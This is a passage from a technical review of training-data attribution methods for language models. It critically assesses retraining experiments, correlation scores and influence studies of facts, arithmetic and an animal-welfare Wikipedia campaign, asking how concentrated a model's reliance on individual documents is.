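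As with the fifty web pages earlier, when some copies of a text are removed, the remaining copies can still have much the same effect on the model. In linear regression, the sum of the copies' individual scores can greatly underestimate the effect of removing them all. An example's leverage h, between 0 and 1, measures how much the model's prediction for that example depends on the example itself. Removing j identical examples changes any prediction by the sum of their scores divided by 1 − jh. The illustrative table below is for 50 copies of one example, each with a score of 0.003 and a leverage of 0.0196.

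| Copies removed | Sum of scores | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 25 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| 45 | 0.135 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 0.150 | 7.50 |

The sum is accurate for removing one copy but too low by a factor of 50 for removing all of them. Park and colleagues start from a formula that includes this correction for single examples, but leave it out of TRAK because it made no meaningful difference in their tests. The correction matters only when the removed examples together determine much of the model's predictions on them, as a full set of duplicates can.

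The sum can also be too high. Park and colleagues suggest that a model might work out which country has the largest pyramid by combining two texts, one saying the pyramid is in Giza and the other that Giza is in Egypt. If the model needs both, removing either one might raise the loss by 2 nats, so the scores would add up to 4, but removing both would still raise the loss by only 2.

Even without such interactions, the two numbers may differ because influence functions describe a small change around the trained model, whereas retraining starts from scratch. So a gap between them doesn't show which approximation failed.

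### Early removal experiments

In the TRAK experiment on factual abstracts, Park and colleagues chose 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning and listed the 500 highest-scoring abstracts for each. The lists overlapped, so they contained 17,914 different abstracts, about 1.1 percent of the fine-tuning data. The equivalent BM25 lists contained 18,146. Separately, 10,780 abstracts were labeled as stating one of the facts. The researchers averaged their results over eight models.

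TRAK's list had the largest effect of the three, but models trained without the 500 abstracts it ranked highest still answered about two thirds of the questions correctly.

The experiment compares the three lists with each other but not with random removal. A fine-tuned model had answered all 50 facts correctly, so a new model trained on all the data might miss a few by chance. These misses could explain part of the smaller accuracy drops for the other two lists.

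Park and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 highest-scoring training examples, less than 0.5 percent of the data, and averaged the results over ten retrained models. The cosine similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36. It fell by 0.11 when they removed the 400 most similar examples instead, and removing the examples chosen by TracIn had no significant effect. Someone who tested only TracIn's ranking might have concluded that no small group of examples mattered.

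Ruis and colleagues tested EK-FAC by removing fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on Wikipedia articles and scored the training documents by their influence on 50 validation examples. They then removed the k most influential documents and fine-tuned five new models from the same pretrained model. They repeated this with documents chosen by TracIn and at random. The table shows the increase in loss per token compared with random removal, calculated for this report from their perplexities.

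| Documents removed | EK-FAC (nats per token) | TracIn (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.030 | 0.007 |
| 300 | 0.040 | 0.013 |

Removing the first 50 documents in the EK-FAC ranking raised the loss about as much as removing the next 200, so the effect is concentrated near the top. However, the ranking covers 50 validation examples together and may hide stronger concentration for individual examples.

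A second table in the same appendix seems to report models trained on only k documents, although Ruis and colleagues describe it as removing the most negative documents. Its random control improves from a perplexity of 27.40 at k = 50 to 24.85 at k = 300, while the random control in the first experiment stays near 22.1. This fits training on k documents much better than removing them, and the figure's caption also mentions retaining the top documents. If that reading is right, the top 100 documents were about as useful on their own (perplexity 24.78) as 300 random ones.

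The researchers also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random or by gradient similarity. This supports using EK-FAC to find documents that affect accuracy, but the experiment only removed fine-tuning data, so it doesn't test the researchers' ranking of 5 million pretraining documents.

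### Removing a grammatical pattern or a fact from pretraining

Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models from scratch, then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or supported particular facts. They chose these sentences by content, not by influence score. They used GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters for training sets of 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens. They used models with 356 million parameters for 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus (a collection of openly licensed text) and 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

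The four grammatical patterns were:

- Reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" and not "herself".
- Negative polarity items such as "anymore", which need a negation or a similar context.
- Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" and not "There are all cars".
- Questions such as "Which girls ran?" and not "Which ran girls?"

A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. For facts, it had to rank the correct answer first among an average of about 32 candidates, for all three phrasings of the question. The researchers considered only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences.

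The filter for a fact removed every sentence that named both of its entities, and sentences that named only one if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. This took out 0.6 percent of the sentences in Common Corpus and 1.2 percent in Wikipedia. The table gives the results for the larger models.

| Test | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained |
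|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 750 | 103 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 86 | 1 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 981 | 1 |
| "Which" questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 587 | 49 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 of 113 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 of 659 | 158 |

Filtering lowered accuracy on facts by 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, and accuracy on a grammatical pattern by up to 32 points. The largest drop in the study was 44 points, for reflexive pronouns in the model trained on 1.3 billion tokens.

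These differences in points exaggerate the contrast, because the models got few of the facts right to begin with. The filter also covered only facts that the original model had gotten right. Of those, the models trained on filtered data lost 46 percent for Common Corpus and 40 percent for Wikipedia, about the same as the 47 percent for reflexive pronouns.

Some of these answers might have changed without any filtering. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model per condition and shuffled the data separately for each, so the two models differ partly by chance. For reflexive pronouns at 68 million tokens, 588 of the 1,000 sentence pairs changed from right to wrong or the reverse, and the filtered model did slightly better overall.

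If chance caused as many losses as gains, the filter itself removed only about 19 percent of the correct answers about facts for Common Corpus and 16 percent for Wikipedia. The researchers suggest another reason for the gains. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, can stop the model from choosing Warsaw over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. A second model trained on all the data, or one trained after removing the same number of random sentences, would help distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers report neither.

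More than half of the filtered facts survived anyway, while accuracy on reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items fell to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

### What the surviving facts say about concentration

The Wikipedia filter removed an average of about 3,600 sentences per fact, yet the model trained without them still chose the correct answer for 60 percent of the facts. The removed sentences could still have held most of the influence on those answers in the original model, because an answer with a wide lead can stay first after a large fall in its probability, as in query A at the start. Testing concentration therefore requires measuring the change in log-probability, not just accuracy.

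The filters also missed some relevant sentences, such as those that used an unexpected name for an entity or named only a very common entity like France. The researchers checked two of the grammar filters by hand, on 100 candidate sentences each. The filter for quantifiers after "there" found 78 percent of the relevant sentences. Because the pattern is common, the model may have learned it from the remaining 22 percent, which could explain why accuracy fell by only 7 points. The filter for "which" questions found 62 percent of the relevant sentences, and only 62 percent of the sentences it removed were relevant, so part of the drop in accuracy on those questions may come from losing other sentences.

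Sindlinger and colleagues then checked which sentences had the highest influence scores. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the top ten sentences named only one of the fact's two entities (Paris but not France, for example), and 19 percent named both. Even 19 percent is far above chance. If 100 of 5 million candidate sentences named both entities (an illustrative figure), a random top ten would almost never include one. But sentences that name only one entity are much more common. Many others could substitute for the ones in the top ten, so removing ten of them would probably change little.

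The grammar results show a similar mixture. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" can support "The boy hurt himself" without containing a reflexive pronoun. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the best method's top ten contained the target pattern 86 percent of the time for quantifiers after "there", but only 30 percent of the time for reflexive pronouns.

Those percentages come from ranking training sentences by how much more they influence the grammatical sentence than the ungrammatical one. For reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items, ranking by influence on the grammatical sentence alone found far fewer relevant examples. An ordinary influence score covers everything that makes a sentence probable, including its subject and vocabulary, so a top share calculated from it may describe the concentration of something other than the behavior being studied.

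These results don't provide a top share or an effective number of documents. The scores are also cosines, so we can't add them up and compare the total with the change after retraining.

### The linear datamodeling score

A researcher can also remove a different random half of the data each time and retrain, rather than removing the top documents. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation, across the remaining subsets, between the summed scores of the documents in each subset and the actual outputs of models trained on it. Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves, trained five models on each and averaged their outputs, then averaged the correlation over 2,000 queries.

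An LDS of 1 means the scores rank all the subsets correctly for every query. With 100 models, a version of TRAK had an LDS of 0.41 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on QNLI.

A method can have a high LDS and still get the top of the ranking wrong. Each document is present in half the subsets, so a document with a score of s contributes s²/4 to the variance of the output. Suppose ten documents have scores of 0.01 nats and a million others have scores of 0.0001 or −0.0001. Each of the ten has a hundred times the influence of an ordinary document, but together they account for only 9 percent of the variance. If a method scored all ten as zero and the rest perfectly, its predictions would still have a correlation of about 0.95 with the actual outputs.

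The opposite error can also go unnoticed. In the earlier example, a sparse regression left out 80 percent of the influence and still had a correlation of 0.999. And the LDS stays the same if every score is ten times too large.

Park and colleagues' results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. They report that TRAK can predict outputs about as well as datamodels, but on CIFAR-10 the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 among training images with nonzero datamodel scores.

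### What random half-corpora reveal

The outputs of models trained on random halves contain information about concentration even without an attribution method. Suppose the effects of documents add up:

f = c + Σ sᵢ zᵢ

Here f is the completion's log-probability, c is a constant, sᵢ is the effect of document i, and zᵢ is 1 if the document is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. If each document has an independent 50 percent chance of inclusion, the variance of f is

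V = ¼ Σ sᵢ²

If one document dominates, the models trained with it and those trained without it form two groups, separated by that document's effect. When each group is normally distributed, two peaks appear only if the gap between the groups is more than twice the standard deviation within a group. One document therefore has to cause more than half of the total variance for two peaks to appear.

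Variation between seeds can hide the two peaks. Vary and colleagues measured a noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43 on CIFAR-10. At that ratio, the choice of subset causes only 23 percent of the variance between single runs, so even a document responsible for all of that 23 percent would not produce two peaks. Averaging each subset's results over many seeds solves this.

Many small contributions give a near-normal spread of outputs, but so do a few equal ones. If ten equally influential documents had all the influence, the outputs would vary like the number of heads in ten coin tosses, which is close to a bell curve. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution, is −2/N for N equally influential documents. With 400 subsets, its standard error is about 0.24, so the test can't reliably distinguish more than about four equally influential documents from a million equally influential ones.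 The near-normal outputs that Vary and colleagues measured are therefore evidence against a single dominant document, but not against concentration in a few dozen.

The variance V gives a more useful limit, because the formula implies that the squared effects of all documents add up to 4V. At most 4V/x² documents can therefore have an effect of x or more, positive or negative. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 nats after correcting for seed noise, no document can have an effect above 0.4 nats, and at most 16 can have an effect of 0.1 nats or more.

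If every subset contains exactly half the documents, the variance depends on how far each document's effect differs from the average effect, so it doesn't reflect influence spread equally over the corpus. Duplicates can also hide influence. If a text has 50 copies, a random half of the documents usually contains between 18 and 32 of them and almost never none, so the output may hardly change even if the model depends on that text. Including or excluding all copies together reveals the dependence.

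### The scale of the evidence

These experiments are small compared with the training of the models in which Grosse and colleagues measured concentration. The largest pretraining run by Sindlinger and colleagues used 5.6 billion tokens and a 356-million-parameter model, less than a hundredth the size of Grosse and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model. Their whole study, including failed runs, took 1,730 GPU-hours. Ruis and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model but only fine-tuned it, and the TRAK tests used a 300-million-parameter language model and a small version of CLIP.

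It isn't clear how the results would change with scale. As the training data grew from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, the effect of filtering fell from 23 to 7 points for quantifiers after "there" but doubled from 16 to 32 points for negative polarity items. For facts in Common Corpus, the effect fell from 9 points at 1.3 billion tokens to 4 at 5.6 billion, though the questions differed because the larger corpus supported more facts. A larger corpus may contain more text that can substitute for what was removed, but a larger model trained on it may also have learned more that filtering can remove.

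## Factual recall compared with arithmetic reasoning

The retraining experiments above compare facts with grammar. The most detailed comparison of facts with arithmetic comes from Ruis and colleagues, who calculated influence scores for two models from the company Cohere. Individual documents seem to matter less for arithmetic than for facts, as one might expect if a calculation depends on many documents that teach the method and a fact depends on the few that state it. Contrary to that expectation, the top documents hold a slightly larger share of the influence for arithmetic.

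### The queries and the documents

The models are the 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions of Command R, which Cohere trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and got half of them right. It also answered 40 reasoning questions. For both models, 20 of these asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other 20 were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) * 7 for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. Each model also answered 20 control queries that looked similar but needed no recall or calculation, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?"

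The researchers drew six random documents from every training batch, for a total of 5 million documents and 2.5 billion tokens. They scored every document with EK-FAC, without filtering any out first. The document gradients come from the pretrained models, but the completions and query gradients come from versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The scores therefore leave out whatever the models learned from the fine-tuning data.

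A reasoning completion includes all the written steps, so it is usually much longer than a factual answer. To compare the two, the researchers divided each score by the completion's information content. For example, a score of 0.01 per nat for a completion of 20 nats means a gain of 0.2 nats.

### Less influence per nat

For any k, the top k documents in the ranking had less total influence per nat on the reasoning queries than on most of the factual queries. This total also varied less across reasoning queries than across factual ones. Both differences were larger for the 35-billion-parameter model. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models rely less on each document when they reason, and that they draw on a more general set of documents. They argue that whether the sample contains a highly influential document depends more on chance for factual queries than for reasoning queries.

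The length of the completions could also explain the lower influence. Like the norm of a document's gradient, the norm of the query gradient may grow only with the square root of the number of tokens, while the information content grows in proportion to it. A completion four times as long would then get half as much influence per nat. The control queries also had higher and more variable influence per nat than the reasoning queries, even though they need no recall, so high influence per nat isn't specific to recalling facts. Many of their completions are short, which fits the length explanation. Comparing factual and reasoning completions of equal length would test it.

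The variation may also be smaller because the 20 slope questions differ only in their numbers, whereas the factual questions cover many subjects. We would expect similar totals for 20 versions of the same question.

### A slightly larger share at the top

Ruis and colleagues measured concentration by fitting a straight line to log score against log rank for each query's top 500 documents. The table gives the average slopes and their spread. The last two columns, calculated from the slopes, show how many times higher the fitted score is at rank 1 than at rank 500.

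| Model and answers | Rank slope, reasoning | Rank slope, facts | Ratio, reasoning | Ratio, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, correct | −0.36 ± 0.03 | −0.34 ± 0.03 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| 7 billion, incorrect | −0.33 ± 0.02 | −0.34 ± 0.04 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| 35 billion, correct | −0.36 ± 0.04 | −0.32 ± 0.05 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| 35 billion, incorrect | −0.38 ± 0.04 | −0.34 ± 0.04 | 10.6 | 8.3 |

For correct answers by the larger model, the top document scores about 9 times as high as the 500th for reasoning and about 7 times as high for facts, which is a small difference. As an illustration, if the scores lay exactly on the fitted lines, the top 50 documents would account for 22 percent of the top 500's total influence for reasoning and 20 percent for facts. The slopes correspond to tail exponents of about 2.8 and 3.1, so both tails are lighter than those Grosse and colleagues found, whichever convention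 they used for the exponent.

The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the test treats every query as independent. The reasoning queries aren't, because many of the same documents influence them. Twenty nearly identical slope questions provide much less evidence than 20 unrelated ones, so the true p-value is probably higher.

The shares of total influence also suggest only modest concentration. In the researchers' example, the top 5 percent of positively scored documents hold 20 percent of the positive influence, compared with about 15 percent for pure noise under the earlier Gaussian baseline.

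A larger share can still mean less influence per nat, because a share doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores. Suppose the total influence is 4 units per nat for a calculation and 10 for a fact. Then 12 percent of the calculation's total is 0.48 units per nat, less than half of the 1 unit per nat that makes up 10 percent of the fact's total.

Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model has to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over more documents. They also suggest that web pages and news probably contain more text relevant to factual questions than to questions about slopes, so relevant documents would continue further down the ranking. As support, they say that the answer to a factual question often appears several times among the top 500 documents, but their counts offer only limited support for this. In the smaller model's rankings, they found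 30 appearances of answers for 22 questions, so at least 14 of those questions had only one.

### Noise and missing documents

Noise might also make the reasoning rankings steeper. The steepest slope, −0.45, is for a question about the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92). The document ranked most influential for that question lists the times of a lunar eclipse seen from the Pacific island of Rawaki in 1946. No other question had an irrelevant document in first place, but the researchers noticed irrelevant documents more often in the larger model's rankings than in the smaller model's.

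They argue that noise can't easily explain the difference between facts and slopes, because it should affect all queries equally. But if the true influence on reasoning is weaker, the same amount of noise would make up a larger share of the top scores for reasoning queries. Gaussian noise with equal variance wouldn't be enough to explain the difference, since the top score would be only about 1.4 times the 500th. A few documents with unusually large gradients could explain it.

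If the top document's score is ten times too high, the slope of the fitted line becomes steeper by only 0.025, so the eclipse document alone probably doesn't explain a slope of −0.45. But if each of the top five scores is three times too high, the slope becomes steeper by about 0.05, which is more than the difference between the slopes for reasoning and facts. Refitting the lines without documents that also rank high for unrelated queries would show whether this happened.

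The sample may also have missed the documents that matter most. Ruis and colleagues consider the possibility that the models rely on rare documents for reasoning, in which case reasoning would depend on fewer documents than the scores suggest. They think this is unlikely for three reasons:

- The top documents are clearly relevant to the reasoning questions, and answers to many of the steps are in the sample without being influential.
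- Scores for questions of the same type are correlated.
- The control queries mostly don't show these patterns.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. If the sample contains one document in 400, as in the earlier illustration, and ten rare documents matter most for calculating slopes, there is a 98 percent chance that the sample contains none of the ten. Because the slope questions share their influential documents, the sample would then miss them for all 20 questions, and the remaining scores could still be correlated. The relevance of the top documents is more convincing evidence. Subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are also so common in text that a model hardly needs rare documents to learn them. But we can't tell from the sample how high the scores go in the rest of the corpus.

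### Whether the top documents contain the answer

Ruis and colleagues then searched each query's top 500 documents for the answer. They used keywords for the top 100 and a larger language model for all 500, and checked the hits by hand. For the smaller of the two models studied, they found the answers to 55 percent of the factual questions, compared with 30 percent for the larger. For the reasoning questions, they found two answers for the smaller model and none for the larger.

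For this search, they divided each score by the norm of the document's gradient and reranked the documents, so the lists they searched differ from the rankings used to calculate the slopes.

The comparison is also stricter for reasoning questions, because the documents must give the result of every step, while for a factual question one document that states the answer is enough. If the result of each step in a two-step sum had an independent 30 percent chance of appearing, both would appear only 9 percent of the time.

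Counting documents instead of complete answers gives a smaller contrast between facts and reasoning. After a further search in a random part of the sample, the researchers had found 43 documents containing the result of a reasoning step for the smaller model, and 9 of them were in the top 0.02 percent of the ranking. For facts, 35 of the 73 documents containing the answer ranked that high. For the larger model, the counts were 4 of 7 for reasoning steps and 15 of 17 for facts. These counts seem to include documents from the search of the top 500, which would make all the proportions too high. They still suggest that documents containing the result of a step sometimes rank high, though less often than documents containing a fact.

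Repetition could explain some of this difference, as with the fifty web pages, because a sum such as 7 − 4 = 3 probably appears very often in the training data. But repetition doesn't always keep documents containing the answer out of the top ranks. Mount Everest's height must also be very common in the training data, yet for the question about the tallest mountain, the answer appears in the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7.

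### Facts without a supporting document

Chang and colleagues avoided the problem of missing documents by scoring the model's whole training corpus. TrackStar put a supporting passage in the top ten for 51.5 percent of facts, compared with 84.5 percent for BM25. For at least 33 percent of the facts, the corpus contained a supporting passage but TrackStar ranked none in its top ten.

The passages BM25 found had less effect on the model than TrackStar's. In the test with one more training step, they raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.83 percent on average, compared with 2.11 percent for TrackStar's passages. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences labeled as stating the fact raised that probability by 0.52 percent, compared with 0.90 percent for TrackStar's choices. This agrees with the TRAK experiment, in which the abstracts that stated a fact weren't the most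 influential.

Many influential passages that don't state the fact still mention part of it. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40 percent of the top ten passages state the fact, and another 40 percent match at least part of one entity's name. Partial matches are more common for rarer facts. For example, when the model completes the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage is about a professor named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may be guessing the city from the name, and any text that links similar names with Ethiopia could help. This would spread the influence on a rare fact over many documents, although Chang and colleagues didn't measure what share of the total influence comes from the top passages.

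For facts that appear in 10,000 or more passages, supporting passages become less common in the top ten. The researchers attribute part of this drop to ambiguous questions. They also suggest that the model learned the most common facts early in training, so the gradients from its final state no longer show much of their influence.

The two studies' findings on model size differ but don't contradict each other. Chang and colleagues found that supporting passages ranked higher as models grew and trained for longer, whereas Ruis and colleagues found fewer answers with their larger model. But the larger model's questions were more obscure (one asked when Yale's Beinecke Library opened), and the two models shared only 16 of their 40 factual questions.

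### Documents that influence many queries

The clearest difference between facts and arithmetic appears when we compare queries with each other. Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of queries. For each type of query, they counted the pairs that correlated more strongly than any pairing with an unrelated type.

| Type of query | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
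|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 120 of 190 pairs | 138 of 190 pairs |
| Two-step arithmetic | 84 of 190 | not tested |
| Linear equations | not tested | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 5 of 780 | 0 of 780 |

The researchers take these correlations as a sign of procedural knowledge, since the questions need the same method with different numbers. But the wording of the completions matters too. Two slope completions identical except for their numbers had a correlation of 0.89, while another pair with the same answer but different line breaks had a correlation of only 0.55. A document's score depends on the query only through the query gradient, so completions with mostly the same words tend to give similar scores. Ruis and colleagues conclude that such superficial similarities explain most of the correlation for linear equations. Scoring only the tokens that contain the results of the calculation would separate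 the method from the wording more clearly.

The documents support the idea that procedures matter. For the larger model, eight documents with a formula or code for calculating slopes filled 51 places in the top 100 lists for the 20 slope questions. For the smaller model, 18 such documents filled 38 places. A worksheet on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. By contrast, the trivia page that ranked first for the question about the tallest mountain was in the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions.

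The rank slopes describe how concentrated influence is for a single query, and there the top documents hold similar shares for facts and arithmetic. But if we added up the scores over many queries, influence would probably be concentrated on far fewer documents for queries about one type of calculation than for the same number of queries about unrelated facts.

The two models' influence scores for training documents were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 over 36 shared prompts. The highest correlation was 0.19, for the capital of Belgium, even though both models gave the same answer. The researchers connect this to the earlier finding that larger models rely on data more abstractly related to the query.

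Model size may not be the reason. In *MathaMAGICal*, models of the same size learned arithmetic with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and their rankings of training blocks had correlations of only −0.01 to 0.09. Yet the scores predicted the results of retraining well within short stretches of a single run. A low correlation between two models therefore doesn't prove that either set of scores is noise. The rank slopes of Ruis and colleagues' two models were very similar, so the degree of concentration may be reproducible even when the top documents aren't.

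### Later work on arithmetic and reasoning

*MathaMAGICal* also tests which kinds of text a model needs. Its models trained on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic, with the arithmetic split evenly among four formats. The test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training. The researchers deleted one format at a time from an eight-epoch stretch of training and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random blocks.

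| Deleted text | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples with every step | 0 |
| Single sums, such as 88 * 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Code that performs the calculation | 139 |
| Descriptions of the steps in words | 143.7 |

The model learned nothing useful without worked examples, although they made up only an eighth of the training blocks. Single sums mattered too, but less. Influence can therefore be concentrated in one kind of text even when it is spread over thousands of blocks. The need for worked examples fits the idea that models learn arithmetic from procedures, but the examples also had the same format as the test problems, so they may have taught the format as well as the method.

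The small effect of deleting code is a reason for caution about Ruis and colleagues' conclusion that code is important for mathematical reasoning. They found that documents from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were 50 to 62 times as common in the top 50 for reasoning as in the training data, but code was also overrepresented among the documents with the most negative scores. In *MathaMAGICal*, worked examples and single sums were each 2.1 to 2.6 times as common as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 percent of blocks. Yet deleting worked examples stopped learning, while deleting single sums had a much smaller effect. Being common at both ends of the ranking therefore doesn't show how much a model needs that kind of text.

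The low scores for reasoning may also come from leaving out the attention layers. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* that much of the benefit of procedural data can be in these layers. They trained very small models on data generated by simple rules, such as removing repeated symbols from a list, and then fine-tuned them on other tasks. Transferring only the attention layers gave 81 percent accuracy on addition, compared with 53 percent for transferring the whole model. The MLP layers mattered more when the digits of the sum were reversed. If large models learn arithmetic partly through attention, scores from MLP layers alone would understate the influence of the documents that teach it.

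Fine-tuning data could also matter, because it may teach a model to write out its steps. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to fine-tuning and focuses on how code and mathematical data interact.

It is also unclear whether arithmetic is a good example of reasoning. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed the components of a model's weights along which the loss has low curvature. This made the models worse at arithmetic and factual recall, but had little effect on logical reasoning or on questions whose answers were in the prompt. They conclude that arithmetic and factual recall both use narrow, specialized structures in the weights. This could help explain why the two have such similar rank slopes, although the experiment doesn't trace those structures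 to training documents. A top share measured on sums and slope calculations may therefore not apply to logical reasoning.

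## Queries about values, persona and behavior

A single completion can express a fact, such as the name of a capital, but a trait like flattery or concern for animals shows only across many prompts. As in the grammar experiments, an influence score for one answer reflects its subject and vocabulary as well as the trait. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that earlier studies of pretraining data didn't check whether high-scoring documents had the property of interest or only shared such features. The tail exponents for the shutdown and paperclips queries are similarly limited, because each describes one conversation rather than a general disposition.

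Behavior also depends heavily on fine-tuning, so an example's share of the influence within one training stage can be misleading. Suppose a fine-tuning example contributes 1 of the 10 nats of positive influence from its stage. Its share is 10 percent of that stage's total, but only 2.5 percent of the combined total if pretraining contributes another 30 nats.

### Averaging over a set of queries

To study a trait, researchers usually average each document's scores over a set of queries. Because a score is proportional to the query gradient, they can also average the query gradients first and score each document once.

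Averaging can completely change the concentration. In the illustrative table below, each of 80 queries has 1 nat of positive influence and no negative scores.

| Document | Score for each query it affects | Share for such a query | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects one query | 0.20 | 20% | 0.25% |
| Affects eight queries | 0.20 | 20% | 2% |
| Affects all 80 queries | 0.05 | 5% | 5% |

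The document that affects all 80 queries ranks first in the average, although it may not rank first for any single query. If each query has its own document with 20 percent of the influence and the rest is very diffuse, the effective number of documents by squared shares (N₂) is about 25 for each query but about 2,000 for the averaged scores. Averaging the 80 top shares gives 20 percent, while averaging the scores first and then taking the top share gives 0.25 percent.

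But averaging over queries can also raise the share of influence assigned to documents that matter for every query, because scores that vary randomly between queries cancel out, as errors do when repeated runs are averaged. Here, the scores that cancel could be errors or real effects specific to each query.

The average also gives more weight to queries with larger scores. If one query's scores are 20 times as large as those of the other 79, its top document holds 4 percent of the average, instead of the 0.25 percent it would hold if all queries counted equally. Dividing each query's scores by their positive total before averaging removes this effect. Reporting each query's shares alongside the average shows whether the same documents matter across queries.

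### A Wikipedia campaign in 236 documents

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia. The group had made 125 edits to 115 articles. The researchers extracted 118 usable sections and added 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles as controls. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on these 236 documents in five orders and calculated influence for each run with MAGIC, which differentiates back through training.

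One set of 80 queries was about the animal-welfare policies and records of companies, politicians and other subjects of the edits. Another 90 were about other aspects of the same subjects, such as how many stores a supermarket has.

| Result, over five training orders | Animal-welfare queries | General queries |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy edits among the ten most influential documents | 10 in every order | 4 to 6 |
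| Mean influence of edits minus mean influence of controls (reduction in query loss) | 0.0028 to 0.0039 | 0.0001 to 0.0006 |

A random ranking would fill the top ten with edits about once in 1,250 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. The researchers also checked the scores by leaving out subsets of documents and retraining. MAGIC ranked the five subsets perfectly in all ten runs. Five subsets can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of occurring at random, far higher than the p-value below 10⁻²³ that the researchers give for each run. Ten perfect rankings are still strong evidence that the scores predict the effect of removing documents in this small experiment.

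However, a top ten made up entirely of edits doesn't show that influence is concentrated in ten documents. If all 118 edits had equal influence and the controls had none, the top ten would still contain only edits but would account for only 8.5 percent of the positive influence. The researchers don't report the top ten's share. The top ten also varied between training orders. A section about a restaurant group's promise to stop using eggs from battery cages appeared in four of the five orders, and several others in three.

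The controls made the contrast sharper, because almost any text about animal welfare should help more with these queries than random Wikipedia passages do. In a separate test with TrackStar and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers compared 36 edited sections with 36 other sections from the same articles. The edited sections filled 68 percent of the top five places for the animal-welfare queries and 52 percent for the general ones. TrackStar ranked documents separately for each query, but MAGIC ranked them for all 80 queries together, so averaging may also have favored the subject the queries shared.

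The scores also don't measure whether the model became more sympathetic to animals. The example queries are questions and search phrases without answers, so the loss seems to measure how well the model predicts the words of the query. In another test, the model fine-tuned on the edits had a perplexity of 8.4 on animal-welfare text, versus 12.4 for the model fine-tuned on the controls. The abstract describes this text as held out, but from the methods it seems to be the same sections the researchers used for training. If so, part of the improvement could be memorization.

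*Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026), a follow-up, gives another reason for caution. It compared passages about the same scene that differed in one feature of the writing. MAGIC's estimates of these features' effects shrank toward zero as the dataset grew, and the largest estimates changed sign between versions. Differences in perplexity almost disappeared once the paired passages used nearly the same animal-welfare vocabulary. The researchers then measured the model's preference between two answers that shared most of their vocabulary but reached different conclusions. Explicit moral vocabulary strengthened the preference for the pro-animal answer, while concrete sensory description weakened it. A document can therefore help a model predict text about animal welfare without making the model favor animal welfare.

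### Why the share doesn't carry over to pretraining

The 118 edits made up half the documents in the experiment. A pretraining corpus also contains news reports, press releases and campaign pages on the same subjects. If, for illustration, 100,000 other documents each had as much influence as one edit, the edits would account for about 0.12 percent of the combined influence, before counting the rest of the corpus.

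Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a frontier model than in their small model. They say a document's influence falls roughly in proportion to the size of the training data, but that developers give Wikipedia extra weight and train on it more than once. They assume a threefold weight, three passes through the data, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, compared with roughly one trillion for their small model's pretraining. With these assumptions, the dilution is about 1.7.

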